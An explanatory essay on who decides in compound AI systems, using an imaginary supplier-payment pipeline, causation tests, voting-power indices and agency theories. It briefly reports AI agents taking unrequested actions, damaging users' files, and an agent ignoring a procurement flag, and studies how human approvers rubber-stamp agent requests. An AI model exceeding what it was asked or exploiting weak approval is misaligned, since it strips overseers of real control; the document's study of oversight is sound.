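# Who decides in an AI system made of models, tools and people

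## Compound AI systems and the question of who decides

A compound AI system produces its results through several interacting parts rather than a single model. The parts usually include one or more large language models (programs that take in and generate text), a search step that fetches documents, software tools that run code or move money, and often a person who must approve certain actions. ChatGPT is a familiar example. Stryker's IBM explainer, *What are compound AI systems?*, describes it as a language model joined to an image generator, a code interpreter, outside data sources and separate models that filter harmful content. When such a system acts, it can be hard to say which part, if any, decided.

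The term "compound AI system" dates from 2024. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, traces it to a Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab blog post in which Matei Zaharia and colleagues observed that better performance was increasingly coming from combinations of components and less from standalone models. A second survey, *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), uses the post's definition, a system that tackles AI tasks "using multiple interacting components". It adds that engineers also use other names for much the same thing, including multi-agent systems, language model pipelines and language model programs. Further training, however elaborate, does not make a single model compound, because there is still only one component.

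### How people build them

A single model uses the same amount of computation on easy and hard requests, has no information about events after its training, and can't be relied on for exact calculation. Using a large model for every request can also waste money. In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026), a small model running on a local machine solved 78% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the rest needed models that cost up to a hundred times more per question. Across three case studies, the paper's compound systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of a single large model's accuracy, with delays up to 60% shorter and costs up to 71% lower.

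The systems that companies run are more constrained than the research literature might suggest. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 development teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 deployed systems. Of the 22 respondents who answered the question about the number of models, 59% used more than one. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the order of the main steps in advance. One insurance system always checks coverage, then medical necessity, then risk, and the model can make choices only within each step. In 68% of the surveyed systems, a person stepped in after at most ten steps. The sample leaned towards the researchers' own contacts, some questions had few responses, and the data end in November 2025, so the percentages are better evidence of how teams tend to build systems than of market shares.

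The habits seem to have lasted. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department. They found many AI agents (models that run in a loop with tools) but few that anyone had deliberately connected to each other. The main exception was coding products that start several worker agents in parallel.

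Systems differ in what controls the sequence of steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, which follow a path set in advance by code, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools. Stryker says more loosely that either programmed logic or a language model may be "in charge". One system can combine both, as when fixed code calls a model that chooses how many searches to run before returning a result.

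### The parts

A component is any part of the system that someone can change or replace separately. By this definition, a human approver is also a component, since a company can give the job to another employee or abolish it.

A model by itself only receives and returns text, and nothing follows unless other software acts on its output. That software is the scaffold, the ordinary program code and prompts that call the models, pass information between components and decide what runs next. Many engineers call it the harness. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the code that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the software that gives the model its tools, but Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, find that the two overlap in practice, and one word is enough for both.

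According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), the scaffold determines which tools are available, what permissions each tool has and when a risky action needs a human's consent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) adds that, where there are several models, the scaffold also has to pick which one acts at each step. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) makes the strong claim that the scaffold, not the model, determines what an AI agent can perceive and how it acts. A test cited by Gertler and colleagues gives this some support. On 50 mobile-app programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with one scaffold and 12% with another. The test did not equalise computing budgets, so some of the gap may come from extra computation.

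Who decides depends a good deal on whether the scaffold enforces a rule or only includes it in the model's instructions. A designer can write "never pay without approval" into those instructions, or can build the payment software to refuse any request without a recorded approval. Gertler and colleagues class the written instruction as operational knowledge, which may shape what the model does but enforces nothing. The refusal belongs to the permission model, the part of the scaffold that sorts actions into automatic, subject to approval, and prohibited.

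Retrieval fetches documents or records from a database and adds them to the model's input. It takes no action in the outside world, but the fetched text is the model's only source for most facts about a particular case. Tools are programs the system uses to compute, look things up and change things, such as a calculator, a search engine or an interface to a bank. A tool normally does what the request specifies, within any limits its builders set.

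An approver is a human who must consent before the system takes a given action. Pan and colleagues found this arrangement in several of the deployments they studied. In one, an AI agent recommends fixes for a computing service and engineers carry them out. The idea is older than AI, and Reid and colleagues compare it to the separation of duties in ordinary organisations, where no single person may both initiate and approve a consequential action.

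The person who approves an AI system's actions is not always the person it serves. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the delegator, who supplies the objective and the authority to pursue it; the operator, who approves or monitors on the delegator's behalf; and the people affected by the outcome, who may be neither. They warn that having a takeover button does not by itself prove that anyone has effective control.

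### Three meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" turns up in engineering, philosophy and law, and it means something different in each.

In the engineering sense, an AI agent is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can take several steps toward completing a task. Reid and colleagues describe the loop as repeated planning, acting and observing the result, and they do not count a system without it as an AI agent. This definition concerns how the software is built and leaves open whether anything in the system has goals.

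In philosophy, an agent is something that pursues goals based on how it represents the world. People are the standard example. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) observes that AI researchers generally apply much looser conditions than anyone applies to humans. One textbook definition it quotes requires only sensors and some means of acting on the surroundings, which a thermostat has. From here on, "agent" has the philosophical meaning unless "AI" or "legal" comes before it.

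A legal agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and can legally bind the principal. A typical example is an employee who signs a supply contract for a company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, requires both parties to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) emphasizes that the relationship allows the agent's acts to change the principal's legal position towards third parties.

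They can do so even if the principal never gave permission. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls ostensible authority, a deal binds the principal if the principal's own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority to make it.

Software fits this legal definition badly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a program does not consent to the principal's control, as a legal agent does. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports a call from some lawyers to amend agency law so that it recognises computer programs as agents.

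### One payment, step by step

An imaginary company has automated its supplier payments. The finance director has set a policy of paying an invoice if the goods have arrived and the amount matches the contract. A planner model proposes payments, and a retrieval system fetches contracts and delivery records. Three reviewing models judge each proposal, a payment tool connects to the bank, and an employee in the accounts department approves payments. A scaffold connects these parts.

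Real systems divide the work in similar ways. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists eight AI agents for accounts payable, including one that checks invoices against orders and contracts, one that proposes payments and one that executes them. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that carried out payments from start to finish, though only in simulation.

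Suppose a packaging firm sends the company an invoice for $12,000, for 400 crates.

1. The scaffold starts the planner and gives it the invoice and the director's policy.
2. The planner requests the contract and the delivery record. Retrieval returns a contract at $30 a crate and a warehouse entry for 400 crates.
3. The planner outputs a proposal to pay $12,000 on Friday, with a short reason.
4. The scaffold sends the proposal and the documents to each reviewing model separately. Each has to answer whether the goods arrived, whether the amount matches the contract, and whether the company should pay. Two reviewers answer yes throughout. The third answers that the delivery is unproven, because nobody signed the warehouse entry, and rejects the payment.
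5. The scaffold applies the aggregation rule, the rule that turns several judgments into one judgment of the system. Here two approvals out of three are enough. With only one approval the scaffold would have dropped the proposal, and the approver would never have seen it.
6. The approver sees the supplier's name, the amount, the planner's reason and the two-to-one vote, and clicks "approve".
7. The scaffold passes the request to the payment tool, which checks that an approval is on record and sends the money.

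The system also keeps a trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and approvals in the run.

The planner is an AI agent because it works in a loop and chooses its own searches, but the reviewers aren't, because each answers once and stops. The approver is the company's legal agent if the company has authorised her to commit its money. These labels don't determine whether the planner, or the whole arrangement, is an agent in the philosopher's sense.

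Many AI systems, like this company's, poll several models and combine their answers. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan study the case in which the models are copies of one another with different prompts. Using a simplified mathematical model, they prove that combining the answers sometimes yields an output that no single query could have produced, and they identify exactly when this happens.

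The reviewers' standard must also come from somewhere, and it may not be written down. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build AI agents, includes a task of flagging supplier invoices that a human should stop. The builder isn't given the rule for flagging and has to get it from the person who wants the invoices checked.

Written rules can also cause errors when they are out of date. *TRACE* (2026) describes a comparable check on a $45,000 invoice. The AI agent worked from a procedure document whose standard process for invoices under $50,000 did not include a review by the procurement department. Current policy required that review above $25,000, but nobody had updated the document. The supplier's record was also flagged for procurement review, and the purchase order listed procurement's approval as pending. The agent did not act on the flag and accepted the order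 because its overall status was "approved".

### Who decided?

The company paid for the crates. Which part of the system decided that it would? Roughly, it is the component whose different choice would have changed what was done, if the other components had stayed the same. There are five candidates.

- One model decided. The planner picked the supplier, the amount and the day, and everything after that could only let the proposal through or stop it. Someone could also point to a reviewer whose vote made up the majority.
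- The scaffold decided. Its code made two approvals sufficient, selected the documents that the reviewers received and laid out the approver's screen, although the programmers who wrote it had never heard of this invoice.
- The approver decided. Without her click the money stays in the bank, and she is the only person who took part in the run.
- The system as a whole decided. Miehling and colleagues argue that agency can emerge at the level of a system from the interaction of simpler parts, and some philosophers hold that a group can be an agent over and above its members.
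- Nothing in particular decided. Many things contributed to the payment, and there may be no further fact about which of them did the deciding. The $45,000 invoice invites this reading, since an outdated document did much of the work and nobody chose to leave it outdated.

Who decides matters for goals, audits and accountability. A goal has to belong to something, so an objective found in the planner shows what the company's payments are aimed at only if the planner has enough influence over them. An inspector can test each model thoroughly and still miss the cause of a bad payment if the voting rule or the approver's screen determined the outcome. Blame and legal liability usually attach to someone who acted, or who knew or intended something, so it matters a great deal whether the clerk who approved the payment, the company that set up the system, or nobody fits that description.

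## What it means to settle an outcome, and what a human approval settles

A component settles an outcome if a different choice by that component would have changed the outcome, with the other components unchanged. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence. Lawyers use much the same idea in the but-for test, under which careless driving caused a crash if the crash would not have happened without the carelessness.

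We can apply the definition to the payment for the 400 crates by changing one choice at a time. If the planner had proposed nothing, the company would not have paid. Two reviewing models approved and the rule required two, so a rejection from either would have blocked the payment. The approver could also have blocked it by refusing. But if the dissenting reviewer had approved, the company would still have paid. So the planner, two of the reviewers and the approver each settled the payment, and "Which part decided?" may have several right answers even when everyone knows exactly what happened.

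Components react to one another, so the others "staying as they were" has to mean that they keep the same ways of responding. If the planner had proposed $13,000, the reviewers would have seen a figure above the contract price, and it would be unreasonable to assume that they would still have approved it. Who settled the outcome also depends on how the outcome is described. The planner settled the amount and the day, while the approver settled only whether that payment went ahead.

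### Contributing, setting the options and holding a veto

Many things contribute to a payment without settling whether it is made. The payment tool has to work, but once an approval is on record, its only task is to make the payment. The warehouse entry and the bank's network are just as necessary, and they don't involve a choice either.

Setting the options is another way to influence a decision, often strongly. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. They argue that organisations whose managers do not bear the financial results of their decisions survive partly by keeping ratification and monitoring separate from initiation and implementation. The payments system has this structure, since the planner,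 which bears no loss from a bad invoice, proposes payments and an approver ratifies them. But she can ratify only the proposals that reach her, so she can't pay a supplier whose invoice the planner missed, or rescue a proposal that the scaffold dropped because it lacked a second vote.

An approver also settles more if her screen lets her correct the amount than if it only lets her allow or refuse it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which catalogues the ways AI products ask for consent, notes that some offer only "allow" and "deny", while the coding product Devin lets users attach comments or changes to a plan.

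A veto is the power to stop something single-handedly. The approver has one because she alone can settle that the company does not pay, but she can't make it pay without the planner and the reviewers. She has this power even when she doesn't use it, whereas settling always concerns a particular outcome. A refusal may cover less than she intends. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, refused several requests and then could not tell whether the AI agent still respected the limit.

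### When more than one cause is enough

Suppose the company relaxes its rule so that a proposal from the planner needs the consent of either the reviewers or the approver, and both consent. Neither settled the payment, because the other's consent would have been enough. If the but-for test were used as a test of causation, it would imply that neither consent contributed to the payment. That can't be right, because there would have been no payment if both had refused.

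Courts dealt with this problem long before it arose in software. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001) discusses a Wisconsin railway case in which two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, merged and burned it down. Whoever started either fire could point out that the house would have burned anyway. In a New York case of 1904, 26 mills had discharged waste into a creek. No mill's waste was enough to cause the stench downstream, and removing any one mill's waste would not have prevented it. The court held that the mills had together caused damage that no single mill had caused.

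Wright's answer is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which develops an idea that Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed in 1959. A condition contributed to a result if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and were together enough to bring about the result, and the set would not have been enough without it. Under the relaxed rule, the planner's proposal, the approver's consent and the rule itself make up a sufficient set (along with background conditions such as a working bank connection). Without her consent, the rest of the set does not produce a payment, so she contributed. The reviewers contributed too, because replacing her consent with theirs gives another sufficient set, in which their consent is necessary. The colour of her screen did not contribute, because any sufficient set that includes it is still sufficient without it.

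A unanimous vote under the original rule is like the case of the mills. If all three reviewers approve, no single approval is necessary, since the other two would be enough, and no single approval is sufficient. But any two approvals, together with the proposal and the approver's consent, form a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if either approval were removed. All three reviewers therefore contributed, though none settled anything alone. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) applies the NESS test to group decisions in the same way, treating each member's decision as an event that may or may not belong to such a set.

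Timing also matters. If one fire had burned the house down before the other arrived, only the earlier fire would have been a cause. Likewise, if an approver clicks after the scaffold has already paid based on the reviewers' consent, her click contributes nothing, although it will appear next to the completed payment in the trace.

The philosophical difficulty is what "sufficient" means. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call Wright's account the most successful and influential recent work on the subject, but they asked Wright what kind of sufficiency the test needs. Logical sufficiency does not work. Wright replied that the set must be causally sufficient, meaning that every condition in the relevant causal law must have existed on the occasion and the law must run from cause to effect. The test therefore relies on some prior understanding of causation. The difficulty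 is less serious for the payments system because the scaffold's code specifies which combinations of consents release the money.

### Shares of power

The NESS test identifies contributors without giving them weights. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes one way to add weights, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. A choice's degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other choices that would have to change before this one became decisive. In the two-to-one vote, each approving reviewer has a degree of 1. In a unanimous vote, each has a degree of 1/2, because one other reviewer would have to switch first.

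Other measures assess the rule itself, before anyone has voted. The best known is the Shapley-Shubik index, from 1954. It is based on every possible order in which the parties could consent one after another. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) explains that the pivotal party in each order is the first whose consent secures the result whatever the later parties do. A party's share of power is the fraction of orders in which it is pivotal.

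The three reviewers count here as a single check, C, alongside the planner, P, and the approver, H. These three parties can line up in six orders. The table gives the pivotal party in each order under the company's original rule and under the relaxed rule.

| Order of consent | All three must agree | P needs only C or H |
|---|---|---|
| P, C, H | H | C |
| P, H, C | C | H |
| C, P, H | H | P |
| C, H, P | P | P |
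| H, P, C | C | P |
| H, C, P | P | P |

When all three must agree, the last to consent is always pivotal. Each party comes last in two of the six orders, so each has a share of 1/3. Under the relaxed rule, C is pivotal only in the order P, C, H, and H only in the order P, H, C. P is pivotal in the other four orders, so the planner's share is 2/3 and the check and the approver have 1/6 each. By relaxing the rule, the company has halved the approver's share and removed her veto, and only the planner can still block a payment alone.

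The shares depend partly on the counting method and on whether the reviewers are counted separately. The Banzhaf index, which *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) compares with the Shapley-Shubik index, ignores order and gives every combination of parties equal weight. Under the relaxed rule, three combinations would fail without P, one without C and one without H, so the Banzhaf shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Under the original rule, if the check is split back into three reviewers and two of their votes are required, the Shapley-Shubik shares become 7/20 each for the planner and the approver and 1/10 for each reviewer.

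*Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) objects that there is no reason for the pivotal voter to get all the credit, or for the order of voting to matter. Shapley and Shubik called the ordered vote "just a convenient conceptual device". In the payments system, the planner actually always goes first and the approver last. The shares are best read as a description of what the rules allow, for someone who knows nothing about how the parties tend to vote. The approver's share of one third doesn't describe how she uses her power.

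### A real veto with little influence

Suppose that 1,000 proposals reach the approver in a year and 50 of them are bad, for example because the invoice is a duplicate or the goods never came. She refuses 2% of them regardless of merit, so she stops 20 payments, of which one, on average, is bad. The company makes the other 980, of which 49 are bad. That is 5%, the same proportion as without her. She settled every one of those 980 payments by the definition, because any of them would have stopped if she had refused it, yet she barely affects which payments pass.

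A simple way to measure her influence is to subtract the share of bad proposals she approves from the share of good ones she approves. She approves 98% of each, so the gap is zero. A colleague who also refuses 20 proposals, all of them bad, approves 100% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones, a gap of 40 points. Their refusal rates are identical, so those rates alone don't show the difference in their influence.

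The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, draw a related distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which projects are worthwhile. She succeeds with probability E, and he succeeds with probability e. If she succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If only he succeeds, she accepts his recommendation, so he has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. If she succeeds 10% of the time and he succeeds 90% of the time, he controls the decision 81% of the time, even though she always has the right to overrule him.

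In this model, it is rational for an uninformed superior to rubber-stamp a subordinate's proposal. They share some interests, and if she overruled the subordinate she might pick something worse. Overload and urgency make rubber-stamping more common because they leave her less time to inform herself. The model fits the payments system only loosely, since the approver there can refuse but can't choose a project of her own. Still, checking an invoice takes time and most invoices are fine, so if she has hundreds to get through and no independent information, saying yes is usually right for her too.

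### How people approve in practice

The largest published figures come from Anthropic, whose coding tool Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reported an earlier figure of 93%. These rates prove little by themselves, since most commands are harmless. Even a perfect approver would approve 95% of the 1,000 invoices. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do push back when asked about the direction of the work rather than a single command.

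Anthropic tested whether approvers notice bad requests by hiring 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replacing the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate, an approver would stop about seven of the 50 bad invoices. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that replaces most prompts and blocked 89% of the same commands.

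Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a comparable drift in ordinary work. They studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people who regularly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the study did not measure code quality directly, and the AI agents received updates during 2025. If their code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments may have been sensible.

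Data on Claude Code use can also be read in two ways. Resilient Cyber reports that new users let the tool proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the tool more often. Some of them may have switched from approving each step to supervising more loosely, while others may just be tired. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described giving up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, and the study warns against interpreting repeated approval as growing trust.

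People without a software background do distinguish between approval requests, though imperfectly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were required by the day's tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the required actions and 40% of the others. Thirty of the 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Participants reported a high degree of control in all three versions of the experiment, including one in which most of the unrequested actions went through, so an approver's sense of control is a poor guide to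 how much control they have.

Researchers who study AI advice call the same weakness automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

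*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks suited to their work. An accounts employee who knows the suppliers is more like those experts, so she might catch more than 13.6% of bad invoices.

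An approver's bias is hard to measure, however. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes a method that counts the cases in which someone first judges correctly and then gives way to wrong advice. A pathologist can look at a slide before seeing the computer's answer, but the accounts employee sees the proposal straight away and may never form her own view, so there is no earlier judgment to compare.

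Weak review also shows up when things go wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage that AI agents had done to users' files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had let all actions through automatically, accepting the risk rather than answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it displayed a command without its effect on the files. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

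### The moral crumple zone

When a bad payment comes to light, the trace will show one human name beside an approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how such a person may end up with the blame. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Unlike a responsibility gap, where nobody answers for the harm, a moral crumple zone leaves someone answering for it, though quite possibly the wrong person.

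One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying emergency cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. In the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot stopped working, and pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring a computer had about four minutes to recover. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

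Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the Three Mile Island accident worse, and does not claim that they were blameless. Not every automated system produces a crumple zone. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had months to trace it before the story became public. Elish's argument is about how the press and the public assign blame, and does not address legal liability.

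The accounts employee was in a position somewhere between that of the Therac-25 technicians and that of the pilots. Her screen showed the two-to-one vote but not the dissenting reviewer's reason, which was that the warehouse entry was unsigned. If the crates never arrived, that reason was the most useful warning in the system, and the programmers who designed her screen had left it off.

There is evidence that people approve fewer unsafe requests when the approval screen gives them more context. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an AI agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Some of the unsafe requests looked harmless unless the reviewer knew about earlier steps. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the screen showed the exact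 details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. When it presented the same facts as a connected account of the consequences, they approved 24.2%, though the difference between these last two results could be due to chance.

Participants with the best screen took about twice as long as those with the conventional prompt (a median of 33 seconds against 16) and approved fewer harmless requests (86% against 92%). But the gap between their approval rates for harmless and unsafe requests was wider, at 62 percentage points against 37. If the same rates held for the 1,000 invoices, the better screen would stop 38 bad payments rather than 22 or 23, but it would also hold up 135 good ones rather than 79. The real numbers would differ, since half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe and only one invoice in 20 is bad. Still, when bad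 proposals are rare, even a modest rise in mistaken refusals affects many good ones.

Selective review can give an approver more time for each decision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement in which fixed rules block dangerous actions, let low-risk ones through and send the rest to a person, according to how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. Suppose such rules send the approver 100 invoices instead of 1,000. In the same total time, she can spend two minutes on each invoice instead of 12 seconds. Whoever wrote the rules then has a large part in settling the other 900, and she will never see any bad invoices among them.

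Fewer requests may not be enough to make people careful. In Yan's experiment, one group set standing rules in advance and so saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything individually. The comparison is imperfect because the rules participants set also determined which actions they saw.

A company can check whether its approver has any influence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if approvals are a formality, an AI agent is more autonomous in practice than the company's policy states. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often approvers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends testing approvers with proposals that contain material errors, with the system blocking those proposals before they can do harm. In the payments system, this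 test would mean mixing a few false invoices with the real ones, setting the payment tool to refuse the false ones, and seeing whether the accounts employee stops them more often than the real ones.

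## What makes something an agent, and where its goals lie

An approver who stops false invoices more often than real ones is responding to where the money would go. The payment tool does not respond to this and sends whatever payment an approved request specifies, even to a supplier that doesn't exist. In the philosophical sense, the approver is an agent and the tool is not, because only the approver pursues goals based on how she represents the world. The planner, the software as a whole and the company are harder to classify, and the main accounts of agency disagree about them.

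### Four accounts of agency

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises three stances that the philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks an observer can take to predict what a system will do. The physical stance relies on the system's physical properties, the design stance on what its makers built it to do, and the intentional stance on the beliefs and desires the observer attributes to it. Roughly, a system is an agent if the intentional stance is the most useful of the three. Someone who assumes that the planner wants to pay valid invoices, and believes whatever the warehouse record states, could predict most of its proposals without reading any code. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree: the better an objective predicts a system's choices, the more goal-directed the system is towards it.

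Good predictions can be accidental, though. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it were trying to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent causally, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. This excludes the rock, which would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap. The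 mouse is an agent with respect to the cheese if it learns of the change and starts going left, but not if it keeps going right.

The same method separates goals from means. The mouse also adapts to how slippery the ice is, but only while the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because it would keep working as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems that learn by trial and error and then stop learning.

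Abel and colleagues argue that classifying a system as an agent requires making some choices first, which together they call a reference frame. They work from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Each condition requires the observer to make a choice. The boundary can go around a person, or around the person and the stick in her hand. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° has a goal if "set the temperature to 20°" counts as one. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

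These choices seem less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues claim. They themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice, and an engineer who wants to know which part to repair has good reason to prefer some boundaries to others. But whether something counts as an agent does depend on such choices. Kenton and colleagues accept that the variables a modeller includes can determine whether their own method finds an agent.

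Some social scientists look instead at the people around the system. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that people attribute agency to one another and to machines, and that the attribution varies with the observer and the setting. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's view that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". On this view, researchers should study when people begin to treat a machine as accountable for its actions. Timaite and Castelle add that companies have a motive to encourage this, because they can shift blame onto their software if they persuade the public that it is an agent. Their account explains more about blame than about behaviour, since the planner would still change its proposals when the records changed even if the accounts department stopped thinking of it as an agent.

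### Five boundaries in the payments system

Suppose the packaging firm closes its bank account, so the instruction that used to pay it now only results in a returned transfer. By the causal criterion, a system that has the goal of paying suppliers should act differently once it learns this. The criterion gives different results depending on where we draw the system's boundary, largely because the boundary affects how this information can reach the system.

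The bare model is a fixed set of numbers that turns text into text, and it receives no information about the bank account. With its prompt, the model can respond to whatever someone writes in that prompt. Kenton and colleagues point out that plain language is enough to inform a human of a change, and it can now inform a language model too. If the prompt mentions the closed account and the planner asks for new details, the planner passes the test.

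Together, the planner and its scaffold can find out without anyone rewriting the prompt, because retrieval may fetch the firm's notice. A forged notice would have the same effect, because an agent acts on how it represents the world, correctly or not. If the system also includes people, the approver can call the firm. The company as a whole can also change the director's policy or have its programmers rewrite the scaffold.

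The table applies all four accounts. In Abel and colleagues' account, whether a system is an agent depends on the chosen frame, so their column lists a choice that would help make each system an agent.

| Boundary | Intentional stance | Causal criterion | A choice of frame that favours agency | Attribution by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Little help in predicting payments | No, after training ends | Producing text is an action | Some chatbot users, but nobody in accounts |
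| Model with prompt | Yes, for proposals | Yes, if it responds to news in the prompt | A goal someone else wrote can be the model's own | Possibly reviewers of its stated reasons |
| Model with scaffold | Yes, though the code often predicts as well | Yes, if it responds to news from retrieval | A new response to new documents is adaptation | Likely, if the product is sold as an "agent" |
| Whole, including people | Yes | Yes, if a person or model in it responds | The approver is inside the system | Unlikely, since nobody has a name for it |
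| Company | Yes | Yes | Employees' acts are the company's acts | Yes, in law and ordinary speech |

The accounts disagree most about the model alone and about the whole system, including its people. Timaite and Castelle cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not, although a frozen model fails the causal criterion whatever its users think. The software combined with its human approver does better on that criterion, because it can respond to a closed account in more ways than the software alone, but few people would think of holding the combination responsible as a unit.

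Adding a person doesn't automatically make a system more responsive. An approver who refuses 2% of proposals regardless of merit would approve payments to the closed account at the same rate as before it closed.

Philosophers disagree about whether even a company is an agent, though Kenton and colleagues use a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit as one of their examples. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) contrasts Christian List, who holds that suitably organised firms really are agents, with Manuel Velasquez, who holds that only conscious individuals literally have intentions. Velasquez argues that people speak of a company's intentions by analogy, or because the law has declared that they should. List's view rests on conditions he developed with Philip Pettit, which not every group meets.

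### Decomposed agency

A single person normally has goals, plans how to reach them, knows something about her situation and can act on it. In a compound AI system, different components can supply these abilities and goals. In the payments system, the director's policy supplies the goal, the planner makes the plans, and retrieval provides most of the knowledge about the particular case. The payment tool can act once the approver has consented.

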